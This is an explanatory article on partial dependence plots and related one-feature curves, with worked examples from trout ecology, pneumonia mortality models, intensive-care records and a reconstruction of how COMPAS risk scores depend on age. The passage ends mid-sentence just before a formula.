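# Partial dependence plots: judging what drives a model's predictions by varying one feature

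## How is a model's output plotted against a single feature?

A partial dependence plot is a graph of a predictive model's average output against one of the model's inputs. If the input is a patient's age, the height of the curve at 60 is the average prediction the model gives when an analyst enters 60 as the age of every patient in a dataset and leaves the rest of each record alone. Friedman introduced the plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a statistics paper mostly about how to build accurate models out of hundreds of small decision trees. These models have no formula that a person could usefully read, and the plot was one of the tools Friedman offered for making sense of them. The plot works on any model whose output is a number.

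Most of these models work on tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a measured property. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, uses a typical table of 1,189 patients from five hospital systems. It has 11 columns of features, such as age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, and another column that records whether the patient has coronary artery disease. A model is a function f that takes a patient's features and returns a prediction, here the probability of disease. The primer matches tools to the questions clinicians ask. Importance scores show which variables matter most, and other methods explain why one patient got a given score. Partial dependence plots show how predicted risk across patients changes as one variable changes.

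Many risk models work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.2 has −1.39, and 0.8 has +1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up any number of terms and still produce a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the standard tool of medical statistics, adds up a contribution from each feature to get the log-odds. A random forest, which Padmanabhan and colleagues fit to the same patients, instead averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a chain of yes-or-no questions, so a feature's contribution can't be read directly from the model.

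Plain logistic regression is an additive model, meaning its output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. A model contains an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes* provides a simple case, in which every model input is either on or off. The effect of input i is the output with i on minus the output with i off. In a linear model, that difference is the weight wᵢ, regardless of the other inputs. If the model also contains products of inputs, the difference is wᵢ plus a further term for every other input that is on.

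An additive model needs only one curve per feature. When features interact, each feature has a curve for every setting of the other features, so showing a single curve means picking one or combining several.

### Holding the other inputs at fixed values

In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, the ecologists Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) fitted a neural network to data from 232 stretches of 13 streams in the French Pyrenees. The network predicted the density of trout from eight features of a stretch, among them elevation, depth, shelter and the speed of the water at the bottom. It fit the data well (an R² of 0.879), but that didn't show how each feature affected the predictions. Lek and colleagues therefore moved one feature at a time through 12 evenly spaced values, from the lowest in the data to the highest, and held the other seven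 constant.

The results depended on the level at which the other seven features were held constant, so Lek and colleagues used five levels. They set all seven features to their minimum, then to their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. This gave five predictions for each of the 12 values of the feature being varied, and they plotted the median of the five. Ecologists call the result Lek's profile.

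The trout profiles were nonlinear. Predicted density was highest at altitudes between 600 and 1,000 metres, fell steeply up to 1,300 and then stayed level up to 1,900, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported a simple decline with altitude. Predicted density also rose with shelter until shelter covered about 2 percent of the area, then changed little, which agreed with an earlier statistical analysis of field data.

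A year later, *Predicting the abundance of minnow Phoxinus phoxinus (Cyprinidae) in the River Ariège* (Mastrorillo, Lek and Dauba, 1997) applied the technique to a network that predicted minnow numbers from ten features at 465 sampling points. A linear regression on the same features explained about 22 percent of the variance. In the network's profiles, predicted numbers rose with sand and gravel, fell with water speed, pebbles and distance from the bank, peaked at intermediate values of depth, cover, boulders and mud, and barely changed with marl.

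Distance from the bank is the exception. In the raw data, minnows were slightly more abundant farther from the bank (a rank correlation of about 0.2), yet the profile falls with distance. The network may have separated the effect of distance from the effects of other variables that change with it, or the fixed levels may have created combinations of inputs for which the network's output means very little. The profile alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

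Six of the ten minnow features are shares of the river bed: boulders, pebbles, gravel, sand, mud and marl. When all six are set to their maximum at once, they add up to more than the whole bed. No such place exists, and the network had no training data from anywhere like it. Lek and colleagues had already asked, in their work on trout, whether to discard combinations that never occur in nature. For the time being, they judged their curves by whether these agreed with what field biologists knew.

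A later R package, NeuralNetTools, partly remedies this. Its function, documented in *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network*, normally holds the other features at six quantile levels, but a user can instead choose the centres of clusters in the data, which at least resemble cases that occur. Park and Lek (2016), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a 2003 comparison that ranked the method second in usefulness among ways of interpreting a network, behind methods that use derivatives. In 2026, *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* still used it to look for good distillation settings, with the other process variables held at set percentiles.

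How much can hang on the fixed value? Take an invented model in which the risk of some disease, in percent, is

risk = 2 + 0.2 · max(age − 50, 0) · (1 + s),

where s is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. Up to the age of 50 everybody's risk is 2 percent. After that it climbs by 0.2 percentage points a year for non-smokers and by 0.4 for smokers, so age and smoking interact. Hold s at 0, and the profile at ages 40, 50, 60 and 70 is 2, 2, 4, 6. Hold s at 1, and it is 2, 2, 6, 10.

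Using five levels and taking the median does not always help. Suppose one person in five smokes. The minimum, first quartile, median and third quartile of s are then all 0, and only the maximum is 1. The median of the five predictions is therefore the non-smoker's prediction at every age, so the plot ignores smokers. A plot in the R package plotmo needs even less computation but has the same defect. *pdp* (Greenwell, 2017) reports that plotmo holds the other numerical features at their medians and the categorical ones at their first levels, and that the package's author calls the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot". In an additive model, the choice of fixed values does not change the curve's shape.

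### Averaging over the cases

Friedman's solution was to combine. Instead of a few artificial levels, the other features take the values they have in the data, one case after another, and the curve is the average:

PD(x) = E[ f(x, X_other) ].

Here x is the value the analyst gives to the feature of interest and X_other stands for all the remaining features. The expectation E runs over the distribution that those remaining features have in the whole population, whatever the value of the feature of interest. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice one averages over n actual cases:

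PD(x) ≈ (1/n) · [ f(x, case 1's other features) + … + f(x, case n's other features) ].

Friedman regarded this as a useful summary so long as the effect of x does not depend too strongly on the other features.

Greenwell sets the computation out as a short recipe, which for age comes to this:

1. Choose a grid of ages at which to evaluate the curve.
2. Copy the reference data, and in the copy overwrite every person's age with the first age on the grid.
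3. Run the model on every row of the altered copy. The model itself stays as it was; nobody refits it.
4. Average the predictions. This is the height of the curve at that age.
5. Do the same for the next age on the grid, and so on to the last, then join the points.

The predictions from step 3 for a single person, across all the ages, form that person's individual curve, which shows how the model's output changes as age varies and everything else about the person stays the same. This is usually called an ICE curve, for individual conditional expectation. The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves, as explained in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn.

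Here is the recipe applied to the invented risk model and a reference dataset of four people.

| Person | Own prediction | Age set to 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, non-smoker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 55, smoker | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 60, non-smoker | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 70, smoker | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Average (partial dependence)** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve. It correctly shows the risk as flat up to age 50 and rising afterwards. The slope after 50, 0.3 points a year, is an average of 0.2 for non-smokers and 0.4 for smokers, so it doesn't describe anyone in either group. It also depends on how many people smoke. If the same model were averaged over a population in which one person in five smokes, the slope would be 0.24. A partial dependence curve always describes a model together with some reference data, so curves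 from two hospitals may differ because their patients do, even if the model is the same.

Every column of the table also uses all four people, so the plot's height at age 70 doesn't depend only on people near that age. It includes a prediction for the 40-year-old with the age changed to 70.

This avoids the worst of the impossible rivers that Lek's profile creates, because when distance from the bank is varied, the other nine features keep combinations that someone actually measured. Some impossible rivers remain. If the share of sand is set to 80 percent in a row that already has 60 percent pebbles, the riverbed adds up to more than 100 percent. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) list both methods among ten ways of interpreting neural networks and object that each can rest on unlikely combinations of inputs.

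### What the curve is in an additive model

In an additive model the average loses nothing. Put f = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … into the definition, with the first feature as the one of interest:

PD(x) = f₁(x) + b + E[f₂(X₂)] + E[f₃(X₃)] + …

Only f₁(x) involves x, and everything after it is the same number at every grid point. The curve is therefore the model's term for that feature, moved up or down by a constant. If the invented model is changed to 2 + 0.2 · max(age − 50, 0) + 3s, smoking adds 3 points at any age. With two smokers among four people, the curve is 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, and its slope after 50 is 0.2, which is now the slope for every person.

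To check whether an additive model was adequate, Friedman fitted models with decision trees of different sizes and compared their predictions. A tree with two end points, or leaves, splits on one feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. A tree with three leaves can combine two features, and larger trees can combine more. Friedman tried this on 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, predicting income from 13 other answers. On a scale where 1 is the error of the best constant guess, two-leaf trees had an error of 0.60 and larger trees 0.59. Friedman kept the additive model, which its 13 curves describe completely. The curve for age rises to a peak at 45 to 54 and then falls.

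In a second dataset, on the chemistry of 13,317 garnets, the error instead fell from 0.57 with two-leaf trees to 0.43 with six-leaf trees. The garnet model needed interactions between features, so single-feature curves could describe it only partly.

### Probability or log-odds

Whether a model is additive depends on the scale of its output. Suppose a logistic regression gives a young non-smoker log-odds of −3 and adds 1 for old age and 1 for smoking. In log-odds, old age has the same effect on everybody. In probabilities, it raises non-smokers from 4.7 to 11.9 percent, about 7 points, and smokers from 11.9 to 26.9 percent, about 15 points. The same model's individual curves are therefore parallel when plotted in log-odds but spread apart when plotted in probabilities.

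The order of averaging and converting to probabilities also matters. If half of the people smoke, the average probability for old people is 19.4 percent, but averaging the log-odds first gives −1.5, which converts to a probability of 18.2 percent.

A classifier's output can be plotted in log-odds or as a probability, and scikit-learn allows either, so readers have to check the axis. Many models add up their terms in log-odds, so that scale keeps an additive structure visible, while probabilities are what a doctor or a patient can act on. Plots described as "log-odds" can also differ by a constant factor. The two-class boosting method in Friedman's paper works with half the log-odds, so a rise of 1 on such a plot is a rise of 2 in the usual units.

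### Grid, marks and vertical axis

The analyst has to choose a grid of feature values at which to compute the curve. In Greenwell's example, a dataset on house values in 506 districts of Boston, the average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values. Using all of them would require 446 passes over the data, when far fewer points would reproduce the curve well. The usual choices are evenly spaced values or quantiles. Even spacing covers the whole range but puts many points where there are hardly any cases. Quantiles concentrate the points where most cases lie, which leaves wide gaps in the tails.

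Either way, a coarse grid can hide changes in the model's output. If the invented model is evaluated only at 40, 60 and 80, the plot joins 2 to 5 with a straight line, as if risk began to rise at 40. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, give examples that are harder to detect. A model of television ratings might have a sharp spike at lunchtime, which a curve evaluated every four hours would miss. A fraud model might react to a salary of exactly 60,000, because that is the default on a form and fraudsters leave it unchanged, and even a thousand grid points could miss that value.

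The output of a model made of decision trees changes only where a feature crosses one of the thresholds that the trees split on, so a grid made of those thresholds captures the curve exactly. For the transaction amount in a fraud dataset, Wettenstein and colleagues needed 66 such points to recover every jump, while 100 evenly spaced points missed some.

The curve doesn't show how many cases lie behind each part of it, so Friedman marked the horizontal axis at the deciles, the values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. If all nine marks fell between 40 and 65, the reader could tell that the curve at 85 is based on few patients of that age, if any. Greenwell's software can also mark the minimum and maximum, and Greenwell advises against drawing conclusions outside the range of the training data.

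For a categorical feature, the plot usually has a bar for each category instead of a line. The computation is the same. In the example, the average predicted risk is 3.75 percent when all four people are set to non-smokers and 5.5 percent when they are all set to smokers. The order of the bars means nothing unless the categories have a natural order.

Analysts often centre a plot by subtracting a constant so that the curve varies around zero, but they don't all use the same constant. Friedman subtracts the curve's mean over the data. In the example, the curve's values at the four people's real ages are 2, 3.5, 5 and 8, so the mean is 4.625. Wettenstein and colleagues subtract the model's mean prediction, which is 5. The two constants would be equal in an additive model, but they differ here because age and smoking interact in the model and the older people in the data happen to smoke more.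 Centring keeps the curve's shape but removes its level, so a reader can no longer tell whether a rise of 3 points starts from 2 percent or from 40 percent.

It helps to check the vertical scale before interpreting a curve's shape, because plotting software often stretches each curve to fill its panel. A feature that moves the prediction by a tenth of a point can then look as influential as one that moves it by ten points. Friedman warns in his captions that the scales differ from panel to panel. Using a common scale makes the curves comparable but flattens the small ones until their shape disappears.

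### The cost of computing the curve

The method runs the model once for every case at every grid value. With 10,000 cases and 100 grid values, that is a million predictions for a single feature, and 11 million for all 11 features of the heart data. Using fewer grid values reduces the number of predictions, as does averaging over a random subset of the cases, which Friedman suggested. The predictions are independent, so several processors can compute them in parallel.

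For decision trees Friedman also found a shortcut that does not touch the data at all. It uses only the tree and a record of how many training cases went each way at each question. To get the height of the curve at age 60:

1. Start at the top of the tree with a weight of 1.
2. At a question about age, follow the branch that a 60-year-old would take, and leave the weight as it is.
3. At a question about any other feature, follow both branches. Multiply the weight on each by the fraction of the training cases at that point that went that way.
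4. On reaching a leaf, multiply its prediction by the weight that has arrived there. The sum over all the leaves is the answer.

For a model with many trees, one applies this shortcut to each tree and combines the results. Scikit-learn calls this the "recursion" method and uses it by default for the tree-based models that support it. The method can't produce individual curves because it doesn't compute predictions for individual data points.

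The shortcut and the full average can disagree. Suppose a tree fitted to the four people splits first on age and predicts 2 for anyone under 50. For people aged 50 or over, it then splits on smoking and predicts 4 for non-smokers and 7 for smokers. At age 60 the full average is 5.5, because two of the four people smoke. The shortcut gives 6, because two of the three people in the training data aged 50 or over smoke, so it weights the leaves 1/3 and 2/3. If a tree makes the same predictions but splits on smoking first, the shortcut weights the two halves equally and gives 5.5. The shortcut can therefore produce different curves for two trees with identical outputs for every input, an inconsistency that Wettenstein and colleagues credit Liu and co-authors with pointing out in 2025. It arises in this example because the older people smoke more. According to scikit-learn's guide, the two methods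 should generally give similar results but differ when features are correlated.

Woodelf++, an algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues, can now compute the exact curve quickly by handling each route from the top of a tree to a leaf separately. A person whose age is set to 60 reaches a given leaf if 60 passes the route's questions about age and the person passes all its other questions. The number of people who pass the other questions is the same at every grid value, so the algorithm can count them once for the whole curve. In the small tree above, two of the four people pass the smoking question, whatever their age is set to. The running time therefore depends on the number of cases plus the number of grid values, while in the simple recipe it depends on the two numbers multiplied together.

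Wettenstein and colleagues timed the algorithm for all features at once on models of 100 trees, each at most six questions deep. They compared it with scikit-learn's full average and with FastPD, a fast method Liu and co-authors published in 2025.

| Data | Grid values | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud: 472,432 rows, 397 features | 5 | 58.5 min | 99 s | 14.5 s |
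| Card fraud | 100 | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 s | 14.8 s |
| Network intrusion: 4,898,431 rows, 127 features | 5 | 72.1 min | 520 s | 95.6 s |
| Network intrusion | 100 | 17 hours (estimate) | 519 s | 96.2 s |

These are times on an ordinary processor; a graphics card cut the 14.8 seconds to 9. Going from 5 grid values to 100 adds almost no time for the two newer methods, which makes it practical to use every threshold as a grid value. Woodelf++ is about six times as fast as FastPD. Compared with scikit-learn's full average at 100 grid values, it is more than four thousand times as fast on the fraud data and about six hundred times as fast on the intrusion data. Friedman's shortcut was already fast. At 5 grid values, scikit-learn's version of it took 3.3 seconds on the fraud data, less than Woodelf++ needed for the same approximation. The advantage of Woodelf++ is in computing exact curves,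 and only for models made of trees. A neural network still needs the full million predictions unless the analyst uses fewer cases or a coarser grid.

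## What have one-feature curves revealed about the effect of age?

A logistic regression that takes age in years gives it a single coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.03, each extra year multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 1.03, whether the person is 20 or 80. A one-feature curve can show that risk stays flat until 50, jumps at a particular birthday, levels off in extreme old age or changes direction. A single coefficient can't show any of these, however precisely an analyst estimates it. For example, Friedman's curve for income peaks at ages 45 to 54, but with one coefficient, predicted income would have to rise with age throughout or fall throughout.

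Friedman's curve was a partial dependence curve, while the medical age curves below are terms that researchers took directly from additive models. Such a term has the same shape as the model's partial dependence curve for age, as long as age does not interact with other features.

### Pneumonia and readmission

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, 10.86 percent of whom died. A good prediction of death would let a hospital admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Each record had 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood test results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They did the same to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving, using a dataset with 3,956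 features, 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

They measured accuracy by AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
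| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model plus terms for pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences are small, so the model with curves that people can inspect predicted almost as well as the models that are too complex to read. For pneumonia, the last model in the table has 46 terms for single features and ten for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues built each term from shallow decision trees and refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients. They averaged the 100 fits and used the spread among them to calculate error bars.

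The pneumonia age curve is this model's term for age alone. It is in log-odds and averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a patient's age adds to the predicted risk. The curve is flat at about −0.27 from age 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, and then rises fast. It passes 0 at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, then levels off among the very old. It also has small upward steps at 67 and 86, and an apparent drop above 100.

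An increase in age from under 50 to 86 therefore adds 0.62 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9. For a patient whose risk would be 10 percent if the age term were zero, the predicted risk is 7.8 percent at age 45 and 13.6 percent at 86.

A straight line from −0.27 at age 18 to +0.35 at 86 would rise by 0.0091 a year. On that line, the odds of death are 34 percent higher at 50 than at 18, while on the curve they are the same at both ages. Between 70 and 86, the odds rise by 16 percent on the line and 42 percent on the curve. Both give the same total change, but the line spreads it over decades in which the curve is flat.

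The curve shows only part of how the model uses age, because some of the pair terms also involve age, including one for age and cancer. A partial dependence plot of this model in log-odds would add the average of those pair terms to the age term at each age.

Caruana and colleagues concluded that the fine detail in their model's curves probably reflects genuine structure. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age into ten bands for the logistic regression, the youngest 18 to 39 and the oldest 89 and over, and had banded the other continuous features too. When Caruana and colleagues gave these banded features to their own model, its AUC fell by about 0.01. They also fitted an additive model with smooth curves called splines. Its age curve rose without the steps, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. But this evidence covers all the continuous features together, so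 the model's advantage could come from how it handles body temperature, for example, while the step at age 67 is noise.

A model made of trees can change its output only by jumping at a threshold, so even a smooth rise appears as a series of steps, and only a jump that stands out from its neighbours needs an explanation. Caruana and colleagues offered several explanations for the jump at 67. Many patients in data from that period would have retired at around 65, which may have changed how active they were, what health insurance they had and how soon they went to a doctor. Pneumonia responds well to antibiotics, so a delay in treatment can be fatal. The error bars around 67 are fairly tight, which makes chance less likely but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

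The step at 86 has wider error bars. Doctors may treat people over 85 differently, perhaps unknowingly, or the step may be an accident of this sample. Caruana and colleagues suggested training on another sample to see whether the step persists. They thought the drop above 100 was probably overfitting, meaning that the model had learned quirks of a few patients. Hardly anyone in the data was 95 or older, and the error bars there are consistent with constant risk. They allowed in a footnote, though, that people who reach such ages may be unusually robust. They were more surprised that risk did not keep rising after 85. Treatment might work equally well beyond that age, other illnesses might be more likely to cause death, or risk might rise and the model might have failed to capture it.

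The readmission model had the same kind of age term, but its curve is nearly flat. Age makes little difference between 2 and 50. The curve then rises slowly to 80 and a little more after that, reaching its highest value at 90 and above, where it is +0.03, a 3 percent increase in the odds. The curve is flat partly because hospitals try not to discharge people who are about to come back, and because some very old patients die at home and so never return. The model also has thousands of other features describing a patient's illnesses, drugs and earlier visits, which leave little for age to explain. An age curve always depends on the model's other features, so a flat one doesn't mean that old age is harmless.

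The pneumonia data covered only adults, but the readmission data included newborns, and its age curve has a shape that no single coefficient could express. For babies up to two months old the term is about −0.04, a larger effect than being 90 has. It is slightly positive between 3 and 15 months, then falls and doesn't return to that level until about age 45. Caruana and colleagues attribute the low value for newborns partly to selection, because hospitals keep babies who look at risk. They needed a separate plot of the first two years to show this pattern. A partial dependence curve computed at one point per year of age would have missed most of it.

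### Steps at round-number ages

If the steps come from the way doctors treat patients, they should appear in other data and change when practice changes. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, using three successive releases of intensive-care records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The releases, MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades of care. For each release, the researchers again fitted an additive model of the risk of death, built from trees and refitted on 100 resamples, and the age curve is the model's term for age.

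To avoid judging the curves by eye, they defined two tests that a computer can run on every curve. One detects jumps by replacing the step at each threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds, then calculating how much less probable this makes the patients' actual outcomes. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients aged 78 or 79 died, and 15 of 100 aged 80 or 81. A step at 80 gives the two groups risks of 10 and 15 percent, while a straight line gives them about 11.25 and 13.75 percent on average. The observed deaths are only about 1.16 times as probable under the step as under the line, which is very little evidence of a jump. With the same percentages in 20,000 patients, the ratio would be about two million.

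The other test looks for reversals by checking whether the curve is rising or falling at each threshold and where that direction changes. Lengerich and colleagues kept only peaks, where risk rises and then falls, because it is strange for patients to become safer as a measurement gets worse. A valley usually just marks a healthy range, as with body temperature.

The age curves showed jumps in risk at 50, 55 and 60 that smoothed out over the three successive releases. A rise at 80 persisted in all three, and Lengerich and colleagues think that treating elderly patients differently could flatten it.

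An invented illness shows how treatment could produce a jump in risk even though the body ages gradually. Without treatment, the death rate is 10 percent at age 70 and rises by one percentage point with each year of age. The treatment has risks of its own, and patients who receive it have a death rate of 14 percent at any age, so it is worth giving only from age 74. The table shows the death rates a hospital would record under three policies. Under the second, the share of patients treated rises evenly from none at 75 to all at 85.

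| Age | No treatment | Treat everyone from 80 | Treat more people with age | Treat from 74, stop at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 76 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 14 |
| 79 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| 80 | 20 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 82 | 22 | 14 | 16.4 | 22 |
| 85 | 25 | 14 | 14 | 25 |

A strict rule to start treatment at 80 makes the recorded risk drop suddenly at that age, and patients between 74 and 80 die at higher rates than necessary. A loosely applied rule produces a hump instead. Lengerich and colleagues obtained both shapes in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. An upward jump, like the one at 80 in the hospital records, requires something like older patients no longer receiving a treatment that would help them.

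For some blood tests, the researchers could check this mechanism against recorded treatments. One was creatinine, which rises in the blood when the kidneys fail. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death is highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and falls beyond that. The use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6, so the sickest patients may look safer because doctors treat them more intensively.

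For age, Lengerich and colleagues report no matching change in treatment, so the case is weaker. MIMIC-IV also has about three times as many stays as MIMIC-II. Estimates from a larger sample are less jagged, so some of the smoothing at 50, 55 and 60 could come from more data rather than better care. The larger sample doesn't explain the rise at 80, but all three datasets come from one hospital's intensive care. The researchers say that only prospective studies, which follow patients forward under known rules, could establish that thresholds cause the deaths.

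### Recovering an age curve from COMPAS scores

Drawing a partial dependence curve requires running the model on altered records. Outside researchers can't do that with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because its developer, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. But ProPublica, a news organisation, had obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used those scores to reconstruct how age affects COMPAS's predictions, and published the result as *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

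COMPAS gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 10, one for crime in general and one for violent crime, which it derives from raw scores that can take any value. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest have negative weights, and the scales for history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with court orders have positive weights. Only the two ages can therefore lower the score.

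In a plot of raw score against age, with one dot per defendant, the lowest dot at each age should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one, because nothing has pushed that person's score up. The lower edge of the dots then shows how the score depends on age alone. This edge bends, although it would be a straight line if the guide's equation were literally true.

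Rudin and colleagues fitted connected line segments to the edge, using 100 defendants for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.3 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.3 to 49.8 | −0.033 |
| General | above 49.8 | −0.021 |
| Violent | up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
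| Violent | above 47.9 | −0.026 |

The violent score falls about eight times as fast at the youngest ages as at the oldest. It drops by 1.2 points between ages 18 and 28, and by 0.26 points between ages 50 and 60.

This is neither a partial dependence curve nor a term that anyone has read out of the model, and it holds only under four assumptions:

- The score is a sum of separate terms.
- No term other than the two for age can be negative.
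- At a given age, the score is lowest for someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose other scales are all at zero.
- For nearly every age, the data contain at least one such person.

Rudin and colleagues could only partly check the last assumption. They had all four questionnaire items for the criminal involvement scale and eight of the nine for violence, but none of the 12 for education and work or the ten for substance abuse. If almost every 20-year-old in the data had some points for lacking a job, the edge would be too high at 20 and would seem to fall too steeply afterwards. The edge also mixes the effects of the two age inputs, because they are equal for everyone on it.

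Another group fitted an additive model to the scores in 2018 and read off its age term. Rudin and colleagues object that the age term in such a model would also reflect missing questionnaire answers that are correlated with age. Using only the lower edge of the scores avoids this problem, but the estimate then relies on about a hundred people.

The shape of the age curve matters because of a well-known finding about race in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica used a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score, adjusting for prior crimes, later offending, sex, the seriousness of the charge and age. The coefficient for being black was 0.477. The predicted probability of a higher score was 17.9 percent for the regression's reference case, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior crimes, and 25.9 percent for a black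 man who was otherwise the same. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison.

ProPublica entered age as three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly described the regression as linear in age, which the published article corrected. Either bands or a straight line can make a score seem to depend on group when it depends only on age. Suppose such a score follows the violent curve above, and every defendant under 25 is 19 in group A and 24 in group B. The 19-year-olds score −2.08 and the 24-year-olds −2.79. A regression with the three bands puts them all in the same band, so it attributes the gap of 0.71 to group membership. A straight line also fails, because the best line through the curve is too low at the youngest ages. A group with more teenagers then seems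 to score higher than its age would justify.

That shows what could happen, and race and age are correlated in the Broward data. To find out whether it did, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and it helped other methods about as little. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

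Even a weak link between race and the score may matter. A gap of about 0.22 points between two groups of equal size would reduce the error by that amount, and four years of age make the same difference for a defendant under 33. The gap could come from the missing questions about work and education, even if the formula doesn't use race. So the reconstruction gives good reason to distrust the figure of 45 percent, but it does not show that the right figure is zero. It also doesn't affect ProPublica's calculation of its other main result, which involved no age term. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

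Northpointe replied in the same journal. A rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quotes the company's objection that they had mistaken "a clearly informal description" of the violent score for a technical one. Northpointe said the guide was for practitioners and that a discussion of "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They took Northpointe's reply as a sign that COMPAS may well transform age nonlinearly, as they had inferred.

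Northpointe also objected to how Rudin and colleagues checked that nothing related to age remained after they subtracted the curve. They had compared models with and without age, but both included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one. Northpointe also explained that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the criminal history plots using arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared in those plots too.

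### What developers do about an implausible curve

In an additive model, a developer can change the curve directly. Caruana and colleagues describe deleting a term or redrawing it by hand. They were thinking of cases such as a term that made asthma look protective, but someone who doesn't believe that pneumonia risk drops above age 100 could also draw a flat line there. Deleting a term does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

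The edit is incomplete if age also appears in pair terms. If the developer deletes a feature and then retrains the model, correlated features can take over its role, so the pattern may return through them. A partial dependence curve can't be edited this way, because it only summarises behaviour that is spread over hundreds of trees or thousands of network weights. To change the curve, the developer has to change how the model learns.

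Modellers usually constrain a feature's effect by requiring that predictions never fall as the feature rises, or that they never rise. Software for boosted trees can enforce this monotonic constraint during training, and according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), the practice is increasingly standard in credit modelling. Because the constraint applies to every case, every individual curve obeys it, and so does their average, the partial dependence curve. But without the constraint, the average can rise steadily even when some individual curves fall. If one person's predicted risk rises by 3 points with age and another's falls by 1, the partial dependence curve rises by 1 point and hides the second person's fall.

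Forcing the pneumonia model to be monotonic in age would remove the drop above 100 but keep the steps at 67 and 86, because both go up. In the readmission model, it would allow the low value for newborns but remove the fall after 15 months, even if that fall is real. Because the constraint can remove real effects as well as artefacts, the developer has to know beforehand which shapes are possible.

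Developers can get this wrong. In *ParamBoost* (2026), a study of how people choose between modes of transport, the modellers required each mode to become less attractive as cost and travel time rose, and the decline to be less steep the longer the trip already was. The data contradicted the second requirement for bus and rail travel times, so the modellers reversed it there. The final model had more meaningful curves but was slightly less accurate. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, uses the same kind of constraint where a model's behaviour conflicts with what clinicians have learned from experience.

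A newer method acts on the partial dependence curve itself. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a neural network to minimise two things at once:

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (distance between the network's partial dependence curve and a target curve).

Both are mean squared differences, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the curve counts. The modeller need not know the target exactly. It is enough to know the kind of shape, for example that the output grows with the logarithm of age:

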